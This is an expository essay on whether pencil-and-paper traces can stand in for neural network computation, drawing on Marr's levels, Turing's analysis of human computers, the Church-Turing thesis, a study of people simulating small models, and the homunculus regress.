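# Human-executable step-by-step traces as accounts of neural network computation

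## The question and the three kinds of trace

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by doing many simple calculations with stored numbers. There are finitely many calculations, each ordinary arithmetic, so a patient person could in principle do them on paper. In logic, an *effective procedure* is a finite list of exact instructions that a person can follow without ingenuity. A *trace* is a finite sequence of written steps that leads from a system's input to its output. The question is whether a trace that a person could carry out can stand in for what the network does, and whether someone with such a trace has interpreted the network. The answer depends on the kind of trace and on what it has to preserve.

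### How a network turns an input into an output

The stored numbers are the network's *weights*. An automatic procedure called training adjusts them a little at a time until the network's outputs on a large collection of examples come close to the desired ones. Nobody chooses the individual values, and they normally stay fixed once training ends.

The network's units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule, called a nonlinearity, to the sum. One common nonlinearity keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the unit's *activation*, which goes to the next layer. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same. A *forward pass* is one run through all the layers, from input to output.

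Suppose a network has two inputs, two units in a middle layer and one output. The first unit has weights 1 and −1, the second has weights 0 and 1, and the output is the sum of their activations. If the inputs are 7 and 4, the first unit computes 1 × 7 + (−1) × 4 = 3, which is positive, so its activation is 3. The second computes 0 × 7 + 1 × 4 = 4. The output is 3 + 4 = 7. If the inputs are 2 and 9, the first unit's sum is −7, which the rule turns into 0, the second unit's activation is 9, and the output is 9. A reader who tries a few more pairs will notice that the network returns the larger input, at least when neither is negative.

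A large language model works in the same way on a much larger scale, except that text must first be converted into numbers. The model has a fixed vocabulary of numbered *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes how a model produces one token in stages. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each input token, transforms these vectors layer by layer, and converts the final result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A selection rule then picks one token, say number 1998, and a table converts it back into a word such as "sleeps". In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a model given a certain five-token opening should assign "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much lower one and "Paris" a lower one still.

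The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Every token takes a complete forward pass, as *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) points out, and each pass depends on the tokens before it. A person working by hand would therefore need the first forty-nine words of a reply before working out the fiftieth.

Only the program's selection of a token can involve chance. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a paper on the type of network behind most current language models, distinguishes the forward computation, which is deterministic, from the selection, which often involves a random draw. To reproduce a particular reply on paper, a person would need a record of the draws as well as the weights, unless the program always selected the most probable token.

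Interpretability research tries to explain what happens between a network's input and its output. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as a human-understandable explanation of a model's outputs and behaviour that draws on the input and the model's internal structure. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some practical goal, such as closer control. This research is needed because developers design the training process but, in almost all cases, do not know what mechanisms it has produced.

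Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program, which no longer contains the programmer's names and comments. The weights correspond to the program and the activations to the program's memory as it runs. A reader cannot understand a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y represent, and the reverse engineer has to work that out from how the rest of the program uses them. Doing so makes it possible to describe the program's behaviour without going through its possible inputs one at a time.

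### Arithmetic traces, recovered procedures and written chains of thought

An *arithmetic trace* lists every multiplication, addition and nonlinearity that a network performs on one input. The calculations for 7 and 4 above are a very short example. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such a trace the "straightforward explanation" and observe that every network has one. If the network f yields y on input x, the written-out computation of f(x) is a formal proof that f(x) = y. They still rate it a poor explanation in most cases, since it is neither concise nor illuminating. It also covers only one input, so 2 and 9 would need a new trace.

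A *recovered procedure* is a shorter algorithm in human terms that researchers extract from a trained network and claim it carries out. "Return the larger number" is a candidate for the small network. Someone who watches an expert play tic-tac-toe and writes down the rules behind the moves is doing something similar. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that tic-tac-toe can unfold in 255,168 ways, yet three rules are enough for unbeatable play. No comparably short description is known for Go, and they expect systems with broad, human-like abilities to be harder to compress than programs that play Go. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) offers a more hopeful view. It accepts that nothing guarantees a satisfying description of every trained network, but considers it reasonable to assume that some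 description is more compressed than a list of all the weights and activity values.

Sharkey and colleagues describe three stages in recovering a procedure from a network. Researchers break the network into parts, propose a role for each part, and then test the proposals. They must test them because a recovered procedure is a hypothesis about the network. Unlike an arithmetic trace, which can be wrong only if it contains a calculation error, a recovered procedure can have no errors in its steps and still fail to describe how the network computes.

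A *written chain of thought* is the intermediate text a language model produces before its answer. If a user asks for the price of three coffees at £2.40 and a cake at £1.80, the model might write that the coffees come to £7.20 and that the cake brings the total to £9.00. This text resembles the working a pupil shows in a mathematics exam. The working is usually how the pupil got the answer, but a pupil can copy the answer from a neighbour and write the working afterwards.

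A written chain of thought is already in ordinary language, so researchers do not have to extract it. Each token comes from a forward pass and becomes part of the input to later passes, so the text can affect the answer, but it contains none of the arithmetic inside those passes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a language *model*, the network that assigns probabilities to the next token, from a language model *system*, the larger software that selects tokens and may run the network many times. They class reading a chain of thought as an attempt to explain the system, which is separate from explaining how the network computed any single token.

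### What "without loss" could mean

A trace might have to preserve the network's outputs. Researchers call this behavioural faithfulness, and it always holds relative to a stated set of inputs. "Return the larger number" agrees with the small network whenever both inputs are zero or more. But for inputs 3 and −2, the first unit's activation is 5 and the second's is 0, so the network outputs 5 instead of 3.

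A stricter standard requires the intermediate steps to match as well, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness. Suppose a person follows "return the larger number" by looking at 7 and 4 and copying down the 7. The answer is right, but the network's middle layer held a 3 and a 4, and the person never produced a 3. A second recipe subtracts the second number from the first, replaces any negative result with zero, and then adds the second number. Both recipes give the same result for all non-negative inputs, but only the second matches the network's intermediate steps.

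One can also ask that the trace help its reader understand how the network works. A trace can meet both of the other demands and still fail this one. An arithmetic trace reproduces the output and every value on the way to it, but for a network with millions of weights, a person could check each line and learn very little. Lillicrap and Kording describe this problem. After training, researchers can inspect all the weights and elementary operations, yet neither the two of them nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how the processing works. If asked how the network tells a cat from a dog, they can only point to the weights. In their view, nobody has so far reached a meaningful understanding without a compact description. They also suggest that a good description would let people write a powerful network directly as high-level code, without training.

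However, brevity is not enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is smaller than the original document but no easier to understand. Researchers use *simulatability* to mean that a person can work through a procedure and reach the output in reasonable time, but this may not be enough either. A clerk can fill in a tax form correctly, line by line, without knowing why the lines are there.

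An account can also be easy to understand but wrong about how the network computes its answer. The person who compares 7 and 4 by eye understands what the small network does but is wrong about how it does it. A written chain of thought may be easy to follow and end in the model's own answer even though nothing inside the network corresponds to its steps.

### Marr's levels of analysis

The neuroscientist David Marr supplied a vocabulary for these differences in his book *Vision* (1982). He held that an information-processing system needs to be analyzed at three levels. The top level, which Marr called the computational level, is the system's goal, meaning what it computes and why. The middle level is the algorithm, meaning the steps that achieve the goal and the way the system represents its information. The bottom level is the implementation, meaning the physical parts that carry out the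 algorithm. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. In the passage that *Blueprints of the Mind* quotes, he insists that one needs to understand aerodynamics before the structure of feathers makes sense.

He and colleagues illustrate the levels with a supermarket cash register. Its goal is addition. Its algorithm depends on the notation. In decimal, the machine adds the rightmost digits first and carries to the next column. In binary, 89 + 12 becomes 1011001 + 0001100, so the columns and carries differ, although the total is still 101 in decimal. Gears or silicon circuits can implement either method. Because several algorithms can achieve the same goal, agreement in outputs does not establish agreement in steps. In the small network, the goal (for non-negative inputs) is to return the larger number, the algorithm adds any excess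 of the first number over the second to the second, and the weights 1, −1, 0 and 1 are part of the implementation.

Sources differ on where to draw the boundary between the algorithmic and implementation levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place multiplication by the weights at the implementation level, so an arithmetic trace is an implementation-level explanation and a recovered procedure is an algorithmic one. The essay *Three levels for large language model cognition* reserves the bottom level for hardware, such as processors and memory chips, and counts the trained model itself as an algorithm. Hardware does matter to an exact trace. A computer may store one third as roughly 0.333333343, so a person working in exact fractions would drift away from the machine's results. Matching them digit for digit requires copying the rounding too. For comparing traces, though, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's placement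 is more convenient because it reserves the middle level for procedures in human terms.

*Three levels for large language model cognition* describes the scheme as a leaky abstraction, with no strict boundaries between levels, and Pillow (2024) objects that Marr favoured the computational level at the expense of the other two. The scheme still helps locate a current disagreement. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject the idea that neural networks are black boxes. They argue that because people designed and built these networks, people know their mechanistic structure, their purpose and the kind of mathematical function they approximate. Experts cannot predict or control everything a network does, they say, but the same is true of pendulums and databases, which nobody calls mysterious.

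In Marr's terms, this is knowledge of the goal and of the implementation. Lillicrap and Kording start from much the same facts and find that a compact account of the level in between is missing. Whether a person without that account understands the network depends partly on what "understanding" means, and Guest and colleagues themselves complain that it is not a technical term in these claims.

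## What a person with pencil and paper can compute

Both sides of this disagreement accept that researchers can look up every weight and every elementary operation in a trained network. Whether this is enough for a person to run the network by hand depends on what people can compute by following rules, and the standard account of that is older than the electronic computer.

### Turing's human computer

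In 1936 the word "computer" meant a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that many thousands of people in business, government and research calculated by rote for a living. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1936) analysed their work in section 9 of *On Computable Numbers*. He wanted to know which numbers a person could calculate by following fixed rules, so he ignored every detail of the work that didn't affect the result.

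Turing began with paper divided into squares for symbols, as in a child's arithmetic book. He replaced the page with a single strip of squares because he thought a calculation never needs the second dimension. Robin Gandy, a logician and Turing's only doctoral student, later complained that Turing had argued this point much too briefly. The complaint matters little for neural networks, because a person can copy a table of weights onto a strip one row after another.

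The person uses finitely many different symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would differ by arbitrarily small amounts of ink and nobody could tell them apart. This restriction matters very little, because a person can always write a sequence of symbols instead of a single symbol, just as 17 is written with the digits 1 and 7.

There is also a limit, which Turing calls B, on how many squares a person can take in at one moment. Nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. A reader looking for Theorem 157767733443477 in a long paper would have to compare the numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking them off in pencil. To see more than B squares, a person looks several times, and each new square lies within a fixed distance of a square already in view.

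The person's next step depends on the symbols in view and on a "state of mind", such as remembering to carry a one. Turing assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter, because if there were infinitely many, some would be so similar that the person would confuse them. Someone who needs a more complicated state of mind can write more symbols on the paper instead. Each elementary step changes at most one symbol or moves the person's gaze to nearby squares, and may also change the state of mind.

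Turing also gave a version of the argument that doesn't rely on states of mind. He imagined a worker who does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets it. Before leaving, the worker writes a note with enough instructions to carry out the next step and write the next note. For a neural network, the note might read: "Multiply the third input by the third weight, add the product to the running total, and write a note for the fourth." The note and the symbols on the paper together determine how far the calculation has got. The worker doesn't need to remember earlier steps or understand anything beyond how to follow the note.

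A machine can do the worker's job. It has one internal state for each of the worker's states of mind, scans the same squares and makes the same changes. The simplest version is a *Turing machine*, which scans one square at a time and moves one square at a time. It can do everything that a machine scanning several squares at once can do, but in more steps.

Kurt Gödel objected that a mind constantly develops, so the number of its states might grow without limit. This may be true of a mathematician inventing new methods, but it is much less plausible for a clerk applying the same rules over and over. Computing a forward pass by hand requires only the clerk's kind of work.

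### Effective procedures and the Church-Turing thesis

Logicians count a method as effective if it meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as follows:

1. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each written with finitely many symbols.
2. If nobody makes an error, it produces the desired result in a finite number of steps.
3. A human being can carry it out, in practice or in principle, with no equipment except paper and pencil.
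4. It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

The truth-table test in logic is an example of an effective method. To find out whether a formula is true in every case, a person writes down every combination of true and false for its variables and checks the formula for each one. A formula with thirty variables has more than a billion combinations, too many for anyone to finish by hand. The test is still effective because the conditions for an effective method set no limit on time or paper.

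The requirement that a method demand no ingenuity is informal. Turing replaced it with an exact definition based on his machines, and the American logician Alonzo Church independently proposed another based on repeated substitution in formulas. The two definitions turned out to cover the same *functions*, meaning the same pairings of inputs with outputs. The *Church-Turing thesis* is that these are all the functions that have an effective procedure, and so that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by rote.

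The thesis has no generally accepted proof. Turing thought that every possible argument for it ultimately appealed to intuition, and in 1954 he wrote of a closely related claim that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof". The philosopher Saul Kripke has since argued that a proof is possible, but his version assumes that a standard system of logic can express the steps of any mathematical argument. The converse is much easier to establish, because a Turing machine's program is a finite list of exact instructions that a person can follow without ingenuity.

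### Why a forward pass is effective

The argument that a person could carry out a forward pass has four premises:

1. The network has finitely many weights, and each weight has finitely many digits.
2. Every operation takes numbers with finitely many digits and returns another such number, following a fixed rule for rounding.
3. There are finitely many operations, in an order fixed in advance.
4. A person can do each operation by a routine method of arithmetic.

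If these premises are true, the weights and the list of operations form a finite set of exact instructions. A person can follow them in a finite number of steps, using only pencil and paper and no judgement. Some networks use operations that few people learn at school, such as raising a number to a fractional power, but computers reduce these to a fixed series of additions and multiplications that a person can do by hand.

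Pineda (2019), in *The Mode of Computing*, gives a shorter argument. Pineda classes practical neural networks as Turing machines because engineers specify them as functions that a Turing machine can compute and run them on ordinary digital computers. A person can follow a Turing machine's program and can therefore follow the network's. Both arguments need only the easy converse of the Church-Turing thesis, that a person can compute whatever a Turing machine can, so doubts about the thesis itself do not affect the conclusion.

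The premise about weights is false for some purely mathematical networks. Theorists often let weights be real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits. Suppose the nth digit of one weight is 1 if the nth Turing machine eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. No Turing machine can compute all of these digits, so nobody could write the weight down by following rules. A network that could extract these digits would compute a function that no effective procedure can compute. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied networks with real-number weights in the 1990s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later work by Siegelmann for examples of hypothetical machines that compute functions Turing machines cannot.

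That power depends on the infinitely many digits. Siegelmann and Sontag also designed a network that uses only fractions and can imitate any Turing machine. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) turns this design into working code. The network stores a stack, a pile of symbols with only the top one accessible, as a single number v. To add a symbol a (0 or 1), it replaces v with (v + 2a + 1)/4. An empty stack is 0, adding a 1 gives 3/4, and adding a 0 on top of that gives 7/16. A person can write down all of these fractions, so the procedure is still effective. However, each new symbol needs two more binary digits. A common computer format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so beyond about a dozen symbols the program no longer matches the mathematical network.

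Storing the weights as voltages or dial positions would not supply the infinite digits either. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) discusses work on analogue computers that assumes their precision is limited. A realistic model of a device cannot depend on differences smaller than the disturbances that affect the device, such as changes in temperature or the pull of the Moon.

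Random sampling raises a different difficulty, because an effective procedure has to lead to a definite result. However, a person needs the record of random draws to reproduce a reply, and that record can count as part of the input. Ladha and colleagues describe a Turing machine with an extra tape of random digits, and a human computer who may flip a coin. Suppose a network gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.90, "Bonn" 0.07 and "Paris" 0.03. The person assigns the numbers below 0.90 to "Berlin", those from 0.90 to 0.97 to "Bonn", and the rest to "Paris". If the next number on a sheet of random numbers is 0.93, the token is "Bonn". Someone without the record of the original draws can still draw tokens with the right probabilities.

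Rounding complicates the premise about a fixed order, because the order of addition can change the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01. Processors that split a long sum among many circuits may group the terms differently, so two machines can get slightly different activations from the same weights and input. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the program selects, and the two texts diverge from there.

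A person can still copy either machine's run if the instructions also give the order in which that machine adds numbers. Some digits of the arithmetic trace therefore depend on how the network is run, as well as on the network and its input.

### Claims about all machines

The Church-Turing thesis concerns what people can calculate by rote. Gandy's Thesis M is the much stronger claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can, which would give a quicker argument that a Turing machine can imitate a neural network. The computer scientist Allen Newell supported a claim of this sort by pointing out that Turing, Church and others had arrived at the same class of functions from different starting points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this inference arguably a fallacy. All of those definitions were attempts to describe what a person can do, so their agreement is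 not evidence about machines in general.

The claim is false if "machine" includes anything one can imagine. An accelerating Turing machine does its first operation in one unit of time, the next in half a unit, the next in a quarter, and so on, so it completes infinitely many operations within two units. It can therefore run any Turing machine's program and report whether the program ever stops. No ordinary Turing machine can do this for every program.

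Gandy defended a narrower version about machines made of separate parts that change in definite steps, with no randomness. He assumed that the parts cannot be arbitrarily small and that no influence travels faster than light. Under these assumptions, each region of the machine depends only on its neighbourhood a moment earlier, and a Turing machine can work out the changes region by region. Gandy did not apply the argument to analogue machines, or to an imaginary Newtonian world where a rigid rod of any length could transmit a push instantly.

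Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018) argue in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* that Gandy's argument fails even for the machines he had in mind. They regard his thesis as an empirical hypothesis that physics might yet confirm or refute. Whether or not it is true, a neural network on a digital computer runs a program whose steps a person can follow.

### The same function by different steps

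The Church-Turing thesis concerns which functions have an effective procedure. It gives no reason to think that two procedures for the same function work alike. Some modern algorithms update every cell of a system at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Turing machine can calculate how such a system will behave but cannot perform its elementary steps, since it changes one square at a time. Similarly, a person with a pencil can compute the same activations as a layer whose units all work at once, but only one unit at a time.

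A more extreme case is a lookup table. For any network with finitely many possible inputs, a person can follow an effective procedure by finding the input in a finished table and copying out the output. For texts of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the table would have about 10<sup>47</sup> lines, but an effective procedure can be of any finite length. The person would reproduce the network's outputs without doing any of its arithmetic. Proving that a network's function is computable therefore cannot establish that a given trace describes the network.

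### A complete trace for a small network

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Bates notes that a single unit cannot compute it. To see why, suppose a unit multiplies the inputs by weights a and b, adds a constant c, and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. For inputs 0 and 0 the output must be 0, so c cannot be positive. For inputs 1 and 0 the output must be 1, so a + c = 1, and similarly b + c = 1. For inputs 1 and 1 the total is then a + b + c = 2 − c. Since c is not positive, the unit outputs at least 2, but the output should be 0.

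Two units in a middle layer solve the problem. With ReLU standing for the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, the network is:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)  
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)  
y = h1 − 2 × h2

The unit h1 counts how many inputs are 1. The unit h2 is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the output subtracts twice h2 to cancel the count of 2. A person can run the network without knowing this. The table below gives the arithmetic trace for all four input pairs, including the multiplications by 1.

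| Step | Operation | Inputs 0, 0 | Inputs 0, 1 | Inputs 1, 0 | Inputs 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × x1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Add steps 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Apply ReLU to get h1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 × x1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 × x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | Add steps 5 and 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | Add −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | Apply ReLU to get h2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
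| 10 | 1 × h1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | −2 × h2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 12 | Add steps 10 and 11 to get y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each column is a trace of twelve steps that a child who can handle negative numbers could fill in. The child could complete all four columns without noticing that the output is 1 when the inputs differ. Steps 5 to 7 repeat steps 1 to 3 because each unit does its own sum. A person would naturally skip the repeated steps, but then the trace would no longer list everything the network does.

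### From twelve steps to 200 billion

Each weight in a network takes part in one multiplication and roughly one addition, so a forward pass needs about two operations per weight. For a language model with 100 billion parameters (its weights and added constants), this comes to about 200 billion operations for one token. A person doing one operation a second, day and night, would need about 6,300 years.

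This estimate is rough. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, which reduces the work, but the estimate also leaves out the operations that relate the tokens of a text to one another, which increase as the text gets longer. One operation a second is also very fast for a person working with many-digit numbers. At a minute per operation, computing the token takes about 380,000 years, and the trace fills five billion pages at forty lines per page.

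Mistakes would ruin the result long before the person ran out of paper. An effective procedure guarantees its result only if the person carrying it out makes no mistakes. Someone who averages one mistake per thousand operations has about a 90 per cent chance of completing a hundred operations without one. Even at one mistake per billion operations, the trace for a single token would contain about 200 mistakes.

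Computer scientists have a theory of which computations are feasible, but it does not separate the ones a person can do with a pencil from the ones they can't. The Cobham-Edmonds thesis, named after two papers from 1965, says that a problem is feasible if some procedure solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Ladha and colleagues try to support the thesis by starting from Turing's human computer. They give the person only a feasible amount of paper and time, then repeat Turing's simplifications one by one until they have a Turing machine that can take only a feasible number of steps.

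Ladha and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not establish that "feasible" has to mean polynomial, and they doubt that any argument of this kind could. If one were precise enough to single out polynomial time, they reason, a parallel argument about a person with a coin would settle the open question of whether random choices ever make an infeasible problem feasible. They also cite the philosopher Michael Dummett's objection to dividing numbers into feasible and infeasible ones. It seems that a person who can count to n can also count to n + 1, yet nobody can count to every number.

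Polynomial time has a simpler problem as a standard for running a network by hand. It describes how the work grows as inputs get longer, so it allows any fixed amount of work at the start, such as the 6,300 years. A procedure can count as feasible in this theory even if no human could complete it for the shortest possible text.

### People running models by hand

Researchers can measure how much people can do in practice. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online, paid them $3.50 each, and asked them to work out the outputs of three small models. The paper gives the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check a computer's calculation of a client's risk score and argue about how small changes in the client's details would alter it.

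One model was a decision tree, a flow chart of comparisons that ends in "yes" or "no". Another was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The third was a neural network. The paper describes it as having a middle layer of three units, but the worksheet it reproduces has two such layers. The researchers trained the models on invented data with two, three or five inputs, so that nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject. They had also planned to use ten inputs, but dropped that after seeing how long people took in the pilot studies.

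For the logistic regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet that led them through each multiplication and addition. They could use a search engine's calculator for the final formula, which makes the task easier than Turing's. After giving an answer, they saw a slightly changed input and had to say what the model would now output. Their earlier figures stayed on the screen, but they had no blanks for redoing the calculation. The researchers chose the inputs so that guessing would be right half the time on each question. They analysed the answers of 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried.

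| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Slack and colleagues conclude that people can simulate all three models, since scores on the original input are clearly better than chance. The result is weak for the network, because if everyone who could not do the task guessed, a score of 60 per cent would mean that only about a fifth could do it. Even a fifth may be too high, because a person can make an arithmetic mistake and still get the right "yes" or "no".

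The study also tested whether the number of operations predicts how hard a model is to run. A program counted the operations each model performed on each input, including comparisons and memory look-ups. In the study's example, a path through five branches of a decision tree takes 17 operations and a path through ten takes 32. A network's count cannot be compared directly with the twelve steps of the exclusive-or trace, because those steps leave out memory look-ups.

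People took longer as the number of operations rose. They took noticeably longer on the network than on the other models, sometimes more than 30 minutes, and Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants persisted only because they feared losing their payment. Accuracy fell with the operation count for decision trees but showed no clear trend for the other two models. With the largest networks, participants consistently failed to get both questions right, which suggests a practical limit of around 100 operations. However, no other model in the study was that large, so the difficulty may have come from the kind of model rather than its size. A language model's 200 billion operations per token are about two billion times this possible limit.

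Participants had the most trouble with changed inputs. After a correction for the number of statistical tests, their score of 54 per cent on the network was not distinguishable from guessing. Yet the worksheet sometimes made the answer easy to find. In the worksheet that Slack and colleagues reproduce, the inputs are −85 and −17, and all three units in the last middle layer have negative totals, which the network replaces with zero. The output then depends only on a constant, and the answer is "no". Changing −85 to −89 lowers two of the totals and leaves the third unchanged, so the answer is still "no". A participant could see this without redoing the calculation, but only by working out how the figures on the worksheet affected one another, which the instructions for filling it in never required.

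## The homunculus assumption, or a person inside the machine

The people in that study could fill in their worksheets without insight because every line required only simple arithmetic. A shorter trace needs larger steps, and a larger step may require the ability that the trace is meant to explain. For example, the instructions for telling dogs from cats could be a single line: "Look at the picture and decide which animal it shows." Almost anyone can follow this, but only because they can already tell dogs from cats.

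The *homunculus assumption* (from the Latin for "little man") is that an agent inside a system could take over the system's work by carrying out its steps, with nothing lost. Turing's human computer, who does a machine's work one step at a time, could be such an agent. The assumption can fail because the agent needs abilities that nobody has explained, or because the agent carries out every step but still lacks something the system was supposed to have.

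### How different authors use the idea

The phrase "homunculus assumption" has no settled use. Allen Newell came close to the phrase in 1980, when he urged psychologists to banish the homunculus, which he described as "the assumption of an intelligent agent" offstage who does all the marvellous things a theory needs. He added that many models just rename this agent the "executive" (quoted in Nizami 2017, *Reductionism ad absurdum*).

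Most authors call this a homunculus fallacy or a homunculus problem rather than an assumption. In *Homunculus Fallacy*, the AI researcher Abram Demski (writing as abramdemski) defines the fallacy as explaining something like agency or consciousness by appealing to a module that solves that very problem. In the classic example, the eye records an image, the optic nerve carries it to the brain, and the rest of the brain then "sees" it, which is the step that needed explaining.

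In research on movement, *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited* makes this complaint about theories with an internal "planner" that works out the best path for a limb. *The illusion of internal models in biological movement* raises the related concern that a prediction stored in the nervous system needs an interpreter, which would need another interpreter in turn. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* objects that homunculus theories of self-control may explain what a person controls but not how.

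Not everyone uses "homunculus" as a criticism. Francis Crick and Christof Koch wrote, somewhat tongue-in-cheek, of an "unconscious homunculus" that thinks and plans outside awareness. According to *The Contribution of Prefrontal Executive Processes to Creating a Sense of Self*, they believed people imagine a single inner agent because people cannot observe the many processes involved.

In nearly all of these cases the little man is too clever, but the assumption as defined above also covers an unintelligent agent who merely follows instructions.

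### The little man who ties shoes

In 1949, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that if acting intelligently always required first thinking intelligently about how to act, that thinking would require earlier intelligent thinking, and so on without end. LibreTexts' *Architectures against Homunculi*, a textbook chapter by Michael Dawson, shows how the same regress can arise for a procedure. Suppose researchers explain a device as performing three steps, then explain the first step by dividing it into four smaller ones. If each of the four needs the same kind of explanation as the original step, the researchers have more to explain than when they started.

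In 1968 the philosopher Jerry Fodor used the example of tying shoes. One could explain how we do it by saying that we notify a little man in the head, who ties them for us, but this doesn't explain how the little man does it. Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* mentions another version, in which the little man follows a rulebook. This explains somewhat more, because he no longer has to know how to tie a shoe. If the book tells him to cross the left lace over the right, pass it underneath and pull, he still has to know how to read and how to cross two laces.

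Fodor thought psychologists could improve a theory by replacing a little man with several others, each with fewer unexplained things to do. According to Figdor, he allowed a little man only as a temporary stand-in for a set of instructions that "makes no reference to unanalyzed psychological processes". The instructions must therefore break down into elementary operations that require no psychological abilities.

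### Helpers who know less and less

The psychologist Fred Attneave argued in 1961 that a homunculus leads to a regress only if it has to do everything. One homunculus could contain another, he suggested, as long as each had some functions that the next one lacked. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar argument in the 1970s, that a homunculus is harmless if it has less than the full ability it helps to explain. Its helpers can be less able still, and so on, until they only answer "yes" or "no" to a simple question and a machine can replace them. Dennett called this *discharging* the homunculi. A *discharged step* is therefore one so simple that carrying it out requires none of the ability being explained.

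The philosopher John Searle rejects this reply in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* but gives a clear example of it. Suppose a computer multiplies six by eight. One homunculus knows how to multiply. A less able one can only add, so it adds six to itself seven times. Others can only convert numbers to binary or operate on binary symbols. Adding 6 and 6 then means adding 110 and 110, column by column, to get 1100. At the bottom are homunculi who only write a zero or erase a one, and together they produce 48 without knowing how to multiply.

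Computer scientists call the operations at the bottom the device's *architecture*. According to LibreTexts, it also includes the objects they apply to and the scheme that determines which operation comes next. In a neural network, the operations are multiplication, addition and the nonlinearity, the objects are weights and activations, and the order is fixed in advance. To end the regress, it is enough that an engineer could describe the circuits that multiply. The same operations could run on vacuum tubes or hydraulic valves, or be done on paper.

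### Objections to the reply

Nizami argues that Attneave assumes the regress away, and that Dennett's version has the same faults. If a homunculus has two functions but a smaller homunculus inside it controls one of them, the larger one controls only the other. The same reasoning applies at every level above, so each homunculus has one function of its own. Nizami concludes that nested controllers must all have the same responsibilities, which contradicts Attneave's idea that the inner ones have less to do.

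This conclusion does not follow. Someone adding five numbers could give four of them to a helper and add the fifth to the total that comes back. The helper could give three of the four to another helper, and so on. Everyone but the last person does one addition, yet each has a smaller task than the person before, and the series ends with someone who has a single number and nothing to add. Nizami also points out that neurons do not sit inside other neurons, as nested homunculi would have to. But Attneave's reply requires only that the tasks be nested, as they are in the addition example, where no person sits inside another.

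Nizami's broader charge is harder to answer. Thoughts are about things, which philosophers call *intentionality*, and Nizami thinks Attneave and Dennett fail because they try to build it from parts that lack it. At the least, Attneave and Dennett describe how a series of ever simpler helpers could explain seeing or understanding without showing that such a series exists.

For neural networks, we know that the series ends in arithmetic. Only the helpers at Marr's middle level, if there are any, remain to be found.

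Searle argues that even the bottom level needs a homunculus, because a voltage counts as a zero or a one only if someone treats it that way. He accepts that this is no problem for an ordinary computer, whose users supply the interpretation. He objects only to the claim that the brain is a computer. His objection therefore does not undermine the arithmetic trace of a network that engineers built to handle numbers.

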